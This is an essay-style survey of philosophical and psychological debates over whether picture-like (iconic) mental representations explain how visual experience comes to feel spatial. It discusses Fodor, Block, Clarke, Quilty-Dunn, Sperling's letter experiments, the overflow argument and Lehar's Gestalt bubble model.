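# Iconic representation and phenomenal space in theories of consciousness

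## Spatial experience and what it would mean for a picture to carry it

Phenomenal space is space as people experience it, with its regions, distances and directions. It differs from physical space, since two stars that look close together in the night sky may be hundreds of light years apart. It also differs from spatial cognition, the model of its surroundings that an animal uses to get about. Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about what gives experience its spatial character. One old idea is that the brain holds something like a picture of the scene. Philosophers call a picture-like representation iconic, or an icon. Its parts stand for parts of the scene, and their arrangement carries information. A discursive (or propositional) representation, by contrast, works like a sentence, with separate symbols that combine by rules. Some theorists think an icon explains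 why the visual world looks spread out, some credit a different kind of internal structure, and some think it is a mistake to look for an inner structure shaped like the scene.

### What needs explaining

*Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* (Haun and Tononi, 2019) begins with someone looking at the night sky, which appears roughly as a two-dimensional canvas. The viewer can pick out a spot anywhere on it, as small as a single star or as large as the whole sky. Each spot covers a region and has a location, a size, a boundary and a distance from every other spot. None of this requires stars, since a completely dark sky still looks extended, and when a star goes out its place remains. So a theory that explains only how the brain registers the positions of objects leaves out the empty space between them.

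Haun and Tononi prefer space to colour as a test case because people can find parts in spatial experience by introspection. The blue of the sky just looks blue, whereas anyone can notice that one patch of sky lies inside another.

It is unclear how far to trust introspection about spatial experience. Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, points to experiments in which people fail to notice large changes between two alternating images, and concludes that the impression of a detailed inner panorama is misleading. These experiments are good evidence against rich detail but weaker evidence against spatial extension, since a person can miss the disappearance of a building while the region where it stood remains in their visual field.

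Haun and Tononi admit that the flat canvas is also incomplete, because they leave aside depth and the viewer's sense of being at the centre. A viewer sees the stars as above her and to her left. In *The Spatial Structure of Unified Consciousness*, Chomanski (2016) treats this perspective as typical of spatial experience. He also argues that everything a person perceives appears within a single space, so a voice behind her and a star in front of her appear some distance apart. A photograph has a viewpoint too, but nothing in it marks that viewpoint as *here*, so a picture theory will need to add something to account for this.

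### One scene, two formats

Take a patch of sky three places wide and three places high, with a white star (W), a red star (R) and darkness elsewhere. As an array:

```
W  .  .
.  .  R
.  .  .
```

As a list of statements:

- There is a white star at row 1, column 1.
- There is a red star at row 2, column 3.
- Every other place is dark.

Anyone who knows the numbering can produce either one from the other, so the two carry the same information, but a reader can get some of it more directly from the array. The array has a mark for each of the nine places, including the seven dark ones, so the reader can see the shape of the gap between the stars. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn, the best-known defender of picture-like mental images, made this a feature of what he called depictive representation. In a passage that Pylyshyn quotes, he says that the shape of the empty space is available along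 with the shape of the objects. The list covers the dark places with the phrase "every other place", and a reader has to work out which they are. But the list is better at expressing generalities, because the array has only seven separate dots and nothing that corresponds to "every other place".

If you tear off the array's right-hand column, the remainder is still a correct picture of the left two-thirds of the scene. Philosophers call this the parts principle. In Jerry Fodor's version, the parts of a picture are themselves pictures of parts of the thing. Clarke (2021), in *Mapping the Visual Icon*, illustrates the principle with a photograph of an origami cat, in which the part that shows the tail is itself a picture of a tail. If you tear the list down the middle, however, you get fragments like "There is a white", which describe nothing. Raftopoulos (2025), in *Compositionality in Visual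 Representations and the Hardwiring of Our Visual System*, writes that symbols combine according to a grammar or a logic, while icons combine as parts of objects combine into whole objects.

Deleting a complete statement does a different kind of harm. Without the first line, the list implies that the top left corner is dark, which is false, whereas an array with a missing corner is merely incomplete. (The catch-all third line is to blame. A list that described all nine places one by one would also just have a gap.)

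Philosophers disagree about how far down the parts principle applies. Half a dot in the array represents nothing. The Brains Blog's *Images, Canonical Decomposition, and Perceptual Recognition* (2023) gives a harder case, an arbitrary slice of Philippe de Champaigne's painting of Saint Augustine. Followers of Fodor count the slice as a representation, but the philosopher Kozak, whose theory the post discusses, does not. Several rival definitions of iconicity differ on cases like this one.

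The formats also differ in what they can leave open. The sentence "There is a star somewhere in the top row" leaves the star's exact position open, but in an array of these marks the star has to go in a particular cell. Adding a question mark for "unknown" does not help, because three question marks across the top row would lose the information that the row contains a star. Kosslyn thought this sort of forced detail was typical of depiction, since one cannot draw a shape without giving it a size and an orientation.

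Pylyshyn explains why asking whether people can imagine a thing without settling such details is an unreliable test for icons in the mind. Someone who imagines the letter B will imagine either a capital or a small one, but that may be only because "imagine a B" means "think of what you would see if you were looking at one", and every printed B is one or the other. The task would then require the detail whatever the format of the mental representation. Pylyshyn adds that people's mental images are often vague in ways that no picture could be.

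Then there is the cost of a more crowded scene. With four more stars the array still has nine marks, while the list grows from three statements to seven. According to Clarke, this contrast is a main reason for positing icons in early vision, because in some search tasks people find the odd item out about as quickly among thirty items as among three. (Clarke himself thinks that the usual picture-like icon cannot explain the full range of search results.)

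Representations are often only partly iconic. In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, Block (2023) gives the example of a US map labeled "Mississippi River". The line on the map has the shape of the river, but the letters do not stand for anything letter-shaped on the ground. A representation can also vary smoothly with its subject without being iconic. Maley points out that theorists class both photographs and thermometers as analog representations, but only photographs as iconic.

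Neighbouring cells of the array are next to each other on the page, but they need not be in a computer's memory. The array's layout may then exist only in the way a program reads the data. Theorists call such a layout a functional space.

### Vehicle and content

The array consists of letters and dots in rows. It represents a white star at the upper left, a red one at the right, and darkness. The letters and dots are the vehicle (the physical or computational state that does the representing), and the arrangement of stars is the content. Block defines content as the way a representation represents the world to be, and format as the structure of the vehicle.

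A vehicle need not have the properties it represents. The word "round", for example, is not round. In Papineau's example, a person having a visual experience of a yellow ball is in an internal state that represents nothing in itself but has the power to represent a yellow ball. The state need not be yellow or ball-shaped. Hurley warns against inferring the properties of the vehicle from those of the content, or the reverse.

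The mistake is particularly tempting with space, where people infer that something inside the viewer's head must be extended because the sky looks extended. Pylyshyn thinks that much research on mental imagery rests on this error, which he calls the intentional fallacy. He argues that when people think they are examining a mental image, they are really thinking about what the image represents, and so they learn nothing about the form of the representation.

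He is right that the inference fails, but its conclusion could still be true. In a photograph of a ball, the patch that represents the ball is usually round, and this is part of how photographs work. The brain might use vehicles like that. Defenders of icons therefore need evidence about the vehicle that does not come from how things look, and they need to explain why the vehicle's layout should affect experience.

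Format does not determine content either. The three-by-three array could equally record who is sitting where in a nine-seat cinema. Fodor, borrowing an example from Wittgenstein, observed that a still picture of a man walking uphill also fits a man sliding down backwards, and concluded that mental pictures would need captions to fix their meaning. Block replies that no caption is necessary if the perceiver's visual system and thought use the picture in only one of these ways. If Block is right, we cannot tell what the picture represents without knowing how the rest of the system uses it.

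### Three claims that need separating

Writers on this subject often slide between three claims about icons.

- The format claim: perception has an iconic format.
- The explanation claim: that format is why experience feels spatial.
- The consciousness claim: having an iconic format helps to make a state conscious in the first place.

Block defends a strong form of the format claim, arguing that being iconic is part of the nature of perception, unconscious as well as conscious. On his view, then, an iconic format cannot be enough to make a state conscious. Pylyshyn's position shows that the format claim need imply little about experience. Block lists him as an opponent of icons in both perception and imagery, yet Clarke notes that in 2003 Pylyshyn conceded them for some early stages of vision. He could do so and still maintain that how things look tells us nothing about the form of the representation.

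The explanation claim requires some perception to be iconic, but not all of it. E. J. Green and Jake Quilty-Dunn, whom Block criticises at length, hold that vision represents individual objects discursively and other things iconically. Someone who agreed with them could attribute the spread-out look of the visual field to the iconic part, and use another theory to explain why any of this is conscious. One could also accept the consciousness claim alone. On that view, a state must have an icon's density of detail to be conscious, unconscious perception might be wholly discursive, and the feeling of space comes from something else, such as readiness to move.

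Haun and Tononi point out that an observer can read spatial positions off a digital camera's sensor just as well as off visual cortex. They conclude that an observer who finds a spatial pattern in neural activity supplies the spatial organisation himself. Since hardly anyone thinks the sensor experiences anything, this is a strong objection to the claim that a picture-like pattern is sufficient for spatial experience, but a much weaker one to the more modest claim that if a state is conscious, for whatever reason, its iconic format makes it feel spatial.

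### Retinotopic cortex

Retinotopic cortex is the best physical candidate for an icon in the brain. In these areas of visual cortex, neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring places in the visual field. Much of the back of the brain is ordered this way, and touch has an equivalent map of the body surface. Haun and Tononi estimate that areas with such maps make up more than a third of the human cerebral cortex, though they call the calculation rough. The maps also relate to experience, since damage to a small part of visual cortex can leave a scotoma, a region of missing sight in the visual field, and electrical stimulation can make a person see a spot of light at about the place the map would predict. Many philosophers therefore take retinotopic maps as support for the format claim, but it is much less clear whether the maps support anything more. Each hemisphere maps the opposite half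 of the visual field, so the cortical "picture" is in two separate pieces, yet the sky does not look divided. Experience evidently does not copy every feature of the layout, and a theory has to say which features count and why. Haun and Tononi suspect that the neat match between places in the world, in cortex and in experience has made the problem look easier than it is, because researchers can use the match to predict where a spot of light will appear without explaining why there is an extended field for it to appear in.

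### The main positions

Defenders of iconic perception hold that vision represents the scene in a picture-like format, and some add that this format gives experience its spatial character. Others say that the brain builds a spatial model of the surroundings, and that this model gives experience its structure. Integrated information theorists such as Haun and Tononi identify the experience of space with the structure of causes and effects that a grid of connected neurons specifies within itself. Descriptionalists think that symbol structures can perform the functions usually attributed to inner pictures, and Pylyshyn takes this as the default view of mental imagery until someone shows otherwise. Externalist representationalists, as Thompson (2008) describes them in *Representationalism and the phenomenology of mental imagery*, hold that the properties found in experience are properties of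 the external things it represents. Thompson rejects both this view and inner pictures, and treats visual imagery as the simulation of a perceptual experience. Sensorimotor theorists such as Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë explain spatial experience by the perceiver's practical grasp of how sensory input changes as she moves.

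## The view that conscious perception has a picture-like format

The best-known argument for icons in perception starts from the fact that adding items to a scene lengthens a list of them but doesn't enlarge an array. Jerry Fodor gave a version of it in his 2007 essay "The Revenge of the Given", where he looked for "item effects", or limits on performance that depend on how many things a person has to represent. If people do worse as the number of items goes up, they are probably relying on something like a list, and if they don't, they may be relying on an icon. Quilty-Dunn points out in *Is Iconic Memory Iconic?* that thirty light-coloured stickers on a dark wall create more edges between light and dark than three do, and that these edges may use up some resources even in an icon. Any resulting limit on performance would depend on the number of edges rather than the number of items.

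Fodor wanted to show that some perception involves no concepts. An icon can register all thirty stickers without containing a symbol for any of them or classifying them as stickers.

Quilty-Dunn, in *Perceptual Pluralism*, adds evidence from the perception of averages. Dan Ariely showed people up to 16 circles of various sizes, then a single test circle. They did better than chance at saying whether the test circle was larger or smaller than the average, yet they could not tell whether it had been in the set. People with prosopagnosia, who have trouble recognising individual faces, can also perceive the average identity of a crowd of 18 faces. Quilty-Dunn infers that vision computes these averages from a representation with no separate entry for each circle or face. The evidence is suggestive, but a visual system could also compute an average from a list and then discard it.

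Tyler Burge has a different reason for thinking that perception is structured like a picture. You can't draw a line without giving it a length, a shape and an orientation, and Burge thinks that vision can't represent an edge without representing these either. He also thinks that we never perceive faces independently of their geometry. Block makes the most sweeping claim, that perception is by nature iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional, while thought need not be any of these. His evidence comes mostly from vision in actual creatures, and he is less sure about robots.

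### Where the picture principle fails

Fodor's version of the parts principle, which requires the parts of an icon to be pictures themselves, is too strong because it excludes many representations that seem picture-like. Clarke gives the example of a seminar seating plan. The name "Mariam" stands for one student, and its position shows where she sits, so parts of the plan stand for parts of the class. But the name is not a picture of Mariam, and no letter in it stands for a part of her. Burge counts a paint shop's colour chit as iconic because it has the colour it represents, but it does not even have parts that represent parts of that colour.

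Photographs satisfy Fodor's principle, but they can violate the related idea that nearby parts of a picture stand for nearby parts of the scene. In Quilty-Dunn's example, someone at the top of the Grand Canyon points a camera straight down. A spot in the photo showing the ground at her feet may be right next to one showing the canyon floor far below.

Fodor's followers usually add a second principle, holism, according to which each part of an icon represents several properties at once. In a colour photograph of a red star, the spot that represents the redness also represents its location. Clarke argues that early vision does not work like this. Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt showed people three coloured letters, such as a blue T, a green X and a red O, for about a fifth of a second, under conditions in which they could not attend to the letters directly. People regularly reported wrong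 pairings, such as a blue O or a red T, but much less often reported colours and letters that had not been there. They had apparently registered the right features and combined them wrongly, which is hard to explain if one part of an icon carries both the colour and the shape.

Visual search raises a similar problem. When an array contains other grey lines and other horizontal lines, the only line that is both grey *and* horizontal takes longer to find as the array grows. Clarke argues that if early vision recorded colour and orientation together at each place, this line should stand out as a single red item does.

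Clarke's alternative is the analogue map. On this proposal, vision keeps a separate map for each kind of feature, and each place on a map holds a value that varies with the feature, much as the mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature. The white star and red star from the earlier example might need two maps like these, where the numbers stand for something like rates of neural firing:

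```
brightness      redness
9  0  0         0  0  0
0  0  6         0  0  7
0  0  0         0  0  0
```

A later process has to combine the maps, and an error at this stage can place the redness on the white star. Researchers have found that such errors are more common between close neighbours, as expected, because noise is more likely to shift a value a short way than a long way.

Treisman had already proposed separate feature maps, and some philosophers thought each place on a map held a simple yes-or-no symbol, such as "red here". Clarke prefers values that vary by degrees because they explain two further facts about search. An odd item stands out only if it differs enough from the others, and a bright item may stand out among dim ones even when a dim item does not stand out among bright ones. He compares this asymmetry to tapping a packet of spaghetti on a table, which makes the longest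 piece stick out but does not help find the shortest.

Quilty-Dunn defends holism in *Sensory Binding Without Sensory Individuals*. He thinks vision combines features even outside attention, which counts against the view that it combines them only once attention arrives. In *Perceptual Pluralism* he cites an experiment that Bronfman and colleagues reported in *We See More Than We Can Report* (2014). They showed people four rows of six coloured letters. A cue beforehand picked out one row, and a cue afterwards picked out the letter in that row that people had to name. On some trials people also had to say whether the colours in a row were varied or similar. They could do this even for the three rows that the task gave them no reason to attend to, and doing it did not make them worse at naming the letter.

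Quilty-Dunn takes the result to show that vision encodes colour automatically when it encodes shape. But people can judge how varied the colours in a row are without knowing which letter had which colour, so one of Clarke's colour maps would explain the result as well as a holistic icon would. The experiment is good evidence that vision registers colours outside the focus of attention, but much weaker evidence that it has already joined them to letters.

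### Five properties of visual icons

In *Visual Icons*, Quilty-Dunn lists five properties that philosophers and scientists have attributed to icons. He argues that these properties occur together in what he calls scene-based early vision, and that icons are therefore a real kind of representation rather than a loose family.

- Item-richness is the capacity to represent many things at once, like the thirty stickers on the wall.
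- Feature-richness is the capacity to represent many properties of those things. The sentence "the cup is maroon" leaves open whether the cup is full, but a photograph that shows the colour will usually show the shape too, and perhaps the coffee and the table.
- Spatiotemporal composition means that the parts of an icon combine by place and time. The cells of an array combine by place, and the frames of a film by time.
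- Holistic composition is the principle that Clarke disputes. It does not require an icon to include every feature. A black-and-white photograph leaves out hue and is still holistic, because the spot that represents the brightness of a place is the only spot that represents anything about that place.
- Analog primitives are smallest meaningful parts that vary by degrees, as a dot in a photograph can be slightly brighter or slightly redder. The letters W and R in the earlier array of stars do not vary in this way, so that array lacks one of the five properties.

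Quilty-Dunn then proposes a theory of why these properties go together. An icon coordinates several dimensions. In a visual icon, some dimensions are mandatory and never repeat a value, while others are optional and can repeat values. For example, a photograph must have locations, and each location occurs only once, but it can lack hue, and the same red can appear at ten locations.

The theory bears directly on phenomenal space because it makes place different in kind from colour or brightness. If visual experience has this format, a colour has to appear somewhere, and the place where a star was can stay in view after the star goes out. Place has much the same role in Clarke's maps, since every map has a spatial layout whatever feature it records. The dispute about holism therefore matters less for phenomenal space than for the study of attention.

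### Sperling's letters and the overflow argument

In 1960 George Sperling published experiments in which he briefly flashed arrays of letters, such as three rows of three or three rows of four. The review *Visual memory* gives the exposure in such studies as 50 milliseconds. When people had to report as many letters as they could, they managed about four. On other trials, the pitch of a tone played just after the letters disappeared told people which row to report. With twelve letters, they could then name about three of the four in that row. They didn't know in advance which row they would have to report, so they must have had about three letters available from every row, or nine in all. This advantage over reporting the whole array disappeared when the tone was delayed by about a quarter of a second.

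Ulric Neisser later called this short-lived store iconic memory. Quilty-Dunn argues that the store does have an iconic format, though the name alone is not evidence of this. People can report only about four items. This limit is an item effect, which suggests that the longer-lasting store, visual working memory, is discursive. Iconic memory, the larger store, does not seem to have the same limit.

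Rensink (2014), in *Limits to the usability of iconic memory*, suggests that iconic memory has several layers, each belonging to a different level of the visual system. He had people search flickering displays and found that they could use the vanished image for at least 240 milliseconds in some tasks, about 190 in others and no more than about 120 in others. If he is right, anyone who wants to explain phenomenal space by iconic memory has to say which layer they mean.

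Block, in *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access*, uses this kind of memory to argue that people are conscious of more than they can report or think about. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Just after the array disappears, a person has detailed information about nearly all the letters.
2. The person consciously saw the letters in that detail.
3. Working memory has room for only about four of them.
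4. So conscious experience holds more than working memory does.

If he is right, several leading theories of consciousness face a serious problem. Global workspace theorists hold that a state is conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, such as those for speech and planning. Higher-order thought theorists hold that a state is conscious when the person has a thought about being in it. Both tie consciousness to a kind of access that seems too limited to cover all twelve letters.

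The argument depends mostly on (2). The partial reports show that the brain held the information, but a brain can hold information that the person doesn't experience. People in these experiments typically say that they saw all the letters but lost some before they could name them, which supports (2). But someone could say this after seeing only that each item was a letter, and not its precise shape.

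In *Perception and Iconic Memory*, Phillips explains Sperling's results without overflow. An event can affect how people experience something that happened shortly before it. The tone in Sperling's experiment may do this, so that a person who hears the tone for the top row experiences that row in detail and the rest more vaguely. With a different tone, she would have had a different experience. On this account, she may never see nine letters in detail at once.

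This explanation works only if the cue comes soon after the display. Other experimenters have found that a cue can still help a second and a half, or even four seconds, after the display has gone, which is surely too late to change what people saw. Those experiments test whether people notice changes. Phillips accepts that his account of Sperling cannot explain them, but he thinks they fail to establish overflow for other reasons.

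One could also question the sharp division between the two stores. Tomić and Bays (2024), in *A dynamic neural resource model bridges sensory and working memory*, use one model to explain both the precise recall people have just after an image disappears and the poorer recall they have a second later. On such models, (3) needs restating, because working memory has a limited resource that it can spread over more or fewer things, rather than four slots. Quilty-Dunn accepts that working memory probably relies on a flexible resource, but he still separates the stores by format. Block could restate (3) in terms of precision, but he would then need to show that people experienced the letters more precisely than working memory could ever record them, which is harder to do by counting letters.

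Annelinde Vandenbroucke and colleagues tried to test (2) more directly by measuring how well people could judge their own accuracy. People did this about as well for items in the short-lived store as for items in working memory, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds of representation are equally explicit. Critics object that each trial cued the position of a single item, so the finding may not apply to the rest of the visual field. It also shows only that people have good insight into an item after being cued to it, which Phillips would expect too.

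### How rich is visual experience?

Other experiments suggest that people experience much less than they think. Some show change blindness, the missed changes that Pylyshyn cites. *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception* recounts that people busy with one task also often fail to notice an unexpected object (inattentional blindness). Zhaoping (2026), in *Vision as looking and seeing through a bottleneck*, argues that people recognise only a tiny fraction of what reaches the retina. On her account, peripheral vision mainly selects where to look next, and central vision recognises what is there.

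Defenders of sparse experience have to explain why the whole scene seems detailed. According to The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Haun, Tononi, Koch, and Tsuchiya*, some of them say that people mistake a summary of the scene for a detailed representation. Ariely's results with circles fit this explanation quite well, because his subjects knew the average size and little else. The same results therefore support icons in vision and count against rich experience. These conclusions are compatible if the icon is unconscious and people experience only the summary.

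Andrew Haun, Giulio Tononi and their co-authors reply that the usual experiments underestimate what people see. When a display consists of small coloured dots, people are bad at reporting the colours far from the centre of gaze. Haun and his co-authors attribute this to the poor resolution of peripheral vision, which nobody disputes, and deny that peripheral experience lacks colour. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, adds that contrast sensitivity and colour discrimination also get worse away from the centre, yet the whole field looks rich and stable.

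In *The unfathomable richness of seeing*, Haun and Tononi (2025) defend the view that visual experience is rich. Their earlier description of the night sky suggests that it is rich in spatial relations, which letter experiments do not measure. Even the three-by-three array has 36 pairs of places, each with its own distance, and 511 regions if any set of places counts as a region. Nobody could report all of these one by one, yet even a completely dark sky looks extended.

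A defender of sparse experience could answer that people work out distances only when someone asks about them. One can calculate all 36 distances between nine points from their coordinates, without storing any of the distances. The ability to answer any question about spatial relations is therefore poor evidence that all the relations were already present in experience. But this answer, like the evidence from change blindness, is less convincing against the claim that experience has spatial extent than against the claim that it has rich detail.

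### Sentence-like structures in vision

Even if vision contains icons, it may also contain representations with separate symbols for separate things. The main candidates are object files, temporary records that the visual system keeps for individual objects as they move. In the standard experiment, by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, two objects each briefly display a letter, the letters disappear, and the objects move. When a letter reappears, people recognise it faster in the object that displayed it before. The objects look identical and have changed places, so the visual system must have linked the letter to the object itself.

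Quilty-Dunn argues that these records are discursive. People can keep track of about four moving objects while failing to notice that one has changed colour or shape, so the symbol for the object seems to be separate from the symbols for its features. The contents can also be very abstract. The speed advantage remains when the first display contains the word "bread" and the second contains "BREAD", and even when the word "apple" is replaced by a picture of an apple. Burge has suggested that vision links each high-level category to a generic shape, such as a typical banana shape. This may explain some cases, but not the apple result, because the word "apple" and a picture of an apple don't share even a generic shape.

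Hafri, Green and Firestone (2023), in *Compositionality in Visual Perception*, extend the argument to shapes and relations. A hand looks like the same hand whether it is open or half closed, and they attribute this to a representation of its skeleton, in which the parts keep their identity while their positions change. People also see relations separately from the things that stand in them. Observers tend to confuse a phone in a basket with a knife in a cup, presumably because in both, one thing contains another. Vision is also sensitive to who does what to whom. In one experiment, people had to locate a particular man in a series of photographs of two people interacting. They were slower when his role changed from one photograph to the next, for example from pushing someone to being kicked, although his role was irrelevant to the task.

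Containment is a problem for Block in particular. On his account, an icon mirrors differences of degree, such as those in brightness or orientation, but a phone is either in a basket or not. Hafri and colleagues do not think vision is fully language-like, however. It may be able to represent that something is red but not that it is *not* red.

Defenders of icons have two main replies. The first is Block's, which treats the object representations in perception as iconic and distinguishes them from object files in working memory. This distinction is reasonable, since people in Kahneman's task have to remember the letter while the objects move, and the slowing in the photograph experiment also depends on the previous picture. It is less obvious how the distinction would help with the skeleton of a hand, which people seem to see at a glance.

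Clarke replies that the evidence counts only against holistic icons. A map can mark where an object is without showing its colour or size, so object files might still be map-like. He admits that the marks on such a map would probably have to be discrete, with an object either present at a place or absent. The map would then resemble the seating plan, which has labels in a spatial layout. Whether to call this iconic is partly a choice of words, but it keeps the layout, which is the part that matters for phenomenal space.

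### From format to consciousness

Even if the defenders of icons are right that early vision uses icons and that people experience most of what the icons represent, it does not follow that being iconic makes a state conscious. In a random-dot stereogram, each eye receives a field of meaningless dots, and a shape appears in depth when the brain matches the two fields. Fodor thought that only icons could explain how vision handles thousands of dots at once. But the viewer sees the shape and not the two separate fields, so if Fodor was right, the viewer does not experience the icons of those fields. Blindsight, in which people respond to things they say they cannot see, may provide other examples of icons that nobody experiences. Block, who thinks that unconscious perception is also iconic, looks to biology rather than format to explain what makes a state conscious.

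Format can still rule out some combinations of views. Quilty-Dunn points out that three claims together imply that visual representations are never conscious: that perception is wholly iconic, that working memory is discursive, and that a representation has to be in a cognitive store such as working memory to be conscious. This conclusion seems false, so we have to reject at least one of the claims. Block rejects the link between consciousness and working memory. Someone who wanted to keep that link could instead say that perception produces some discursive representations, as Quilty-Dunn does on other grounds. Neither choice implies that icons have a special connection to consciousness.

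Higher-order theorists face a version of the same problem. If a visual experience is conscious because of a thought about it, and thoughts are discursive, it is hard to see how the thought could capture a whole field of detail. The thought "I am seeing a white star at the upper left", for example, leaves out the dark regions and nearly all the distances. The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb has proposed that higher-order theories need map-like higher-order states. A map of one's own visual state could represent many of its parts at once, together with their arrangement. But on any higher-order theory, a perception is conscious because another state represents it, and the format of that other state affects only how much of the perception becomes conscious and in what arrangement. It is also unclear why a map of a map should feel spatial if the original map, on its own, does not feel like anything.

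The explanation claim is that conscious experience feels spatial because its format is iconic. This does not require icons to be conscious in themselves. However, most of the evidence for icons concerns capacity, and a format that isn't iconic could have the same capacity. A table with one row for each place in the scene and columns for brightness and hue would have an entry for every dark place and list each place exactly once. A system that could read all the rows at the same time would find a red star among thirty white ones as fast as among three, and would do just as well on Sperling's letters. The table differs from an icon because its rows can be shuffled without changing what it represents, whereas shuffling the parts of a picture produces a picture of something else. A defender of the explanation claim has to show that this difference affects how experience feels, which search times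 and letter counts cannot show.

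## The view that the brain builds a spatial model shaped like experience

Some theorists think that vision ultimately produces a three-dimensional model of the viewer's surroundings, with her body at the center, and that experience has its spatial structure because the model does. They take the icon to be more like an architect's model than a photograph. Lehar (2003), in *Gestalt isomorphism and the primacy of subjective conscious experience*, makes the boldest case for this view. He builds on G. E. Müller, who argued in 1896 that because a brain state encodes each experience, the experience can't contain more information than that state.

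Wolfgang Köhler helped found Gestalt psychology, the school that studied how people perceive organised wholes. He held that an experience and the brain process behind it share a structure, a view called psychophysical isomorphism. He thought that if someone sees one star between two others, the brain process has parts that stand in a matching relation.

According to Lehar, Köhler required only a functional isomorphism, in which the brain behaves as if it had the right physical layout, so seeing a square doesn't require a square patch of active brain tissue. Lehar illustrates this with a block resting on a surface. A painted cardboard model would match the experience in its actual shape. A model flattened like a bas-relief would still match functionally if its depth scale shrank by the same amount, because the block would span as many units as before in every direction. The viewer wouldn't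 notice even if the model were crumpled like the folds of the cortex, because her standard of straightness would be crumpled too. The model's cells could also be scattered at random, as long as the connections between them still let the system move and rotate the block as a whole. Lehar rules out a model with only a few flat layers, like stage scenery, because it would lose the depth of most points.

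So Lehar would accept even the shuffled table of places, as long as the row for each place still had working connections to the rows for neighbouring places. His theory does not need the tidy layout of retinotopic cortex, though he thinks it is more efficient because the connections can be shorter.

### Lehar's argument

Lehar's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A visual scene looks volumetric. It contains solid objects with coloured surfaces, every visible point has a definite depth, and there is empty space around and between the objects.
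2. An experience is the same thing as a physical state of the brain, viewed from the inside.
3. So the experience can't have more information, or more dimensions, than the brain state has.
4. The experience has a value for every point in the volume, including the empty ones, and all these values are present at once.
5. So the brain state must have an explicit value for every point too, and must preserve the relations between them.

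For (1), Lehar points to cases that a flat picture with depth labels can't represent. Stephen Grossberg had modelled how people see a bright triangle in a figure that contains only its corners, by letting neural activity spread across the region where the triangle appears. To model depth, he used the differences between the two eyes' images, which give a single depth for each direction. But someone looking through a window can see the glass and the tree behind it in the same direction. Lehar also cites a figure made of real rods that point inwards around an empty circle, where people see a glowing disc hanging in the gap. These cases show that a direction can have more than one depth in experience, but not that every point of the intervening air has its own value, since a list could have two entries for that direction, one for the glass and one for the tree.

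Premise (2) commits Lehar to the view that the inside of your skull lies beyond the dome of the sky as you see it, because the whole perceived world is a state of your brain. He reports that colleagues who agree that everything they perceive is in some sense in their heads call this absurd, although he thinks the two statements are equivalent. He adds that the claim is true only topologically and doesn't mean that there is a small sky inside the skull. He thinks the alternatives are worse. Either people perceive outside objects directly, which he considers magical because light and nerves have to come in between, or experience is in a separate realm that science can't reach.

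A critic can accept all this and still reject the step to (5). In an earlier commentary, *Gestalt isomorphism and the primacy of the subjective perceptual experience*, Lehar (1998) argues for this step by claiming that the neural representation cannot have fewer dimensions than the percept. But a code can have fewer dimensions than what it represents. The addresses in a computer's memory form a single line, and the memory can still hold a three-dimensional scene. Lehar has to agree, because he allows the cells of his model to be scattered anywhere. So (3) supports only a limit on the amount of information.

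Claim (4) is meant to close this gap. Luiz Pessoa and his co-authors had already disputed it in 1998, arguing that the brain could represent a red surface by recording its edges and its colour, without an entry for each point inside. Lehar replies that the experience would then be richer than the brain state, and that some non-physical "mind stuff" would have to hold the extra information. He assumes that the experience itself has an entry for each point. If the experience represents the surface only as red all over, a short code can have the same content, as in the earlier example of the list of stars.

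### Does a brain need to be spatial to represent space?

The philosopher Dan Lloyd used the distinction between vehicle and content to argue, against Lehar, that a brain need not be spatial to represent space. Lehar's article contains two answers to this objection.

Lehar never required a literally spatial layout. *Gestalt bubble*, a discussion of his proposal, attributes to him the view that a device needs a three-dimensional topology in how it functions, however its parts are arranged, to have a volumetric experience of space. This reading makes Lehar's position more plausible, but it also concedes much of Lloyd's point.

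Lehar's other answer is an analogy with videotape. The magnetic patterns on a tape store a film without resembling it, and Lehar says that they count as a film only because a machine can read them and display the images on a screen. He concludes that the brain must also lay its information out as a spatial image, because otherwise the image we experience wouldn't exist anywhere. But a screen is useful because people look at it, and Lehar denies that anyone looks at the image in the brain. When critics object that an inner picture needs a little person to view it, he replies, reasonably, that information in the brain only has to be available to other processes. If those processes can use the information without looking at it, perhaps they can also use it in a non-spatial form, like the patterns on the tape.

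The same difficulty applies to Fourier transforms. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves of different spacings and directions, instead of giving a value for each place, and it keeps all the information. Lehar says that if the brain used one, the world would look like a Fourier transform, which is absurd. Yet he also says that a crumpled or scattered model would not make the world look crumpled or scattered. A system can shift or rotate an image by operating on its transform, so a Fourier code can behave in many ways as if it had a spatial layout. If functional isomorphism is only about behaviour, such a code may well qualify. If it requires a separate value for each place, it is a claim about the vehicle, and Lehar needs evidence for it beyond how things look.

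### The Gestalt bubble

Lehar's own model is a block of small elements. Each is either transparent, which stands for empty space, or opaque, which stands for a bit of surface with a particular tilt. An opaque element pushes neighbours in its own plane to become opaque and take on the same tilt, and pushes neighbours outside that plane to become transparent. From a random start, these interactions should produce a smooth sheet that can flex like the skin of a bubble. Köhler and his colleague Kurt Koffka had used soap bubbles as an example of how local forces can produce a global shape without a template.

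A line in the retinal image adds a constraint. The edge that caused it could be at any depth, so the model projects the line back through the whole block, and the sheet tends to fold or break where the projection meets it. Countless arrangements in depth could produce an image of three lines that meet in a Y, but the model is biased towards right angles, so it settles into one of two states, a corner that points towards the viewer or one that points away. People looking at a Y can see it flip between these two.

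The block also has to fit an unlimited outside world into a finite space. Lehar thinks that experience does this as well, since the stars seem to lie on a dome at a limited distance. He replaces the block with a ball that has the viewer's body at the centre. Directions stay the same, and a real distance *r* becomes

ρ = π − 2 arctan(1/(2*r*)),

where the unit of *r* is the gap between the eyes. The result runs from 0 at the viewer to π at infinity. If the eyes are 6 cm apart, half of the ball's radius covers the first 3 cm of space, and about 97 per cent of it covers the first 60 cm. A house across the street and a mountain would both lie in the thin outer shell. Lehar treats the formula merely as one way to compress depth, and a larger unit would give distant things more room, but the unit would then no longer come from the spacing of the eyes.

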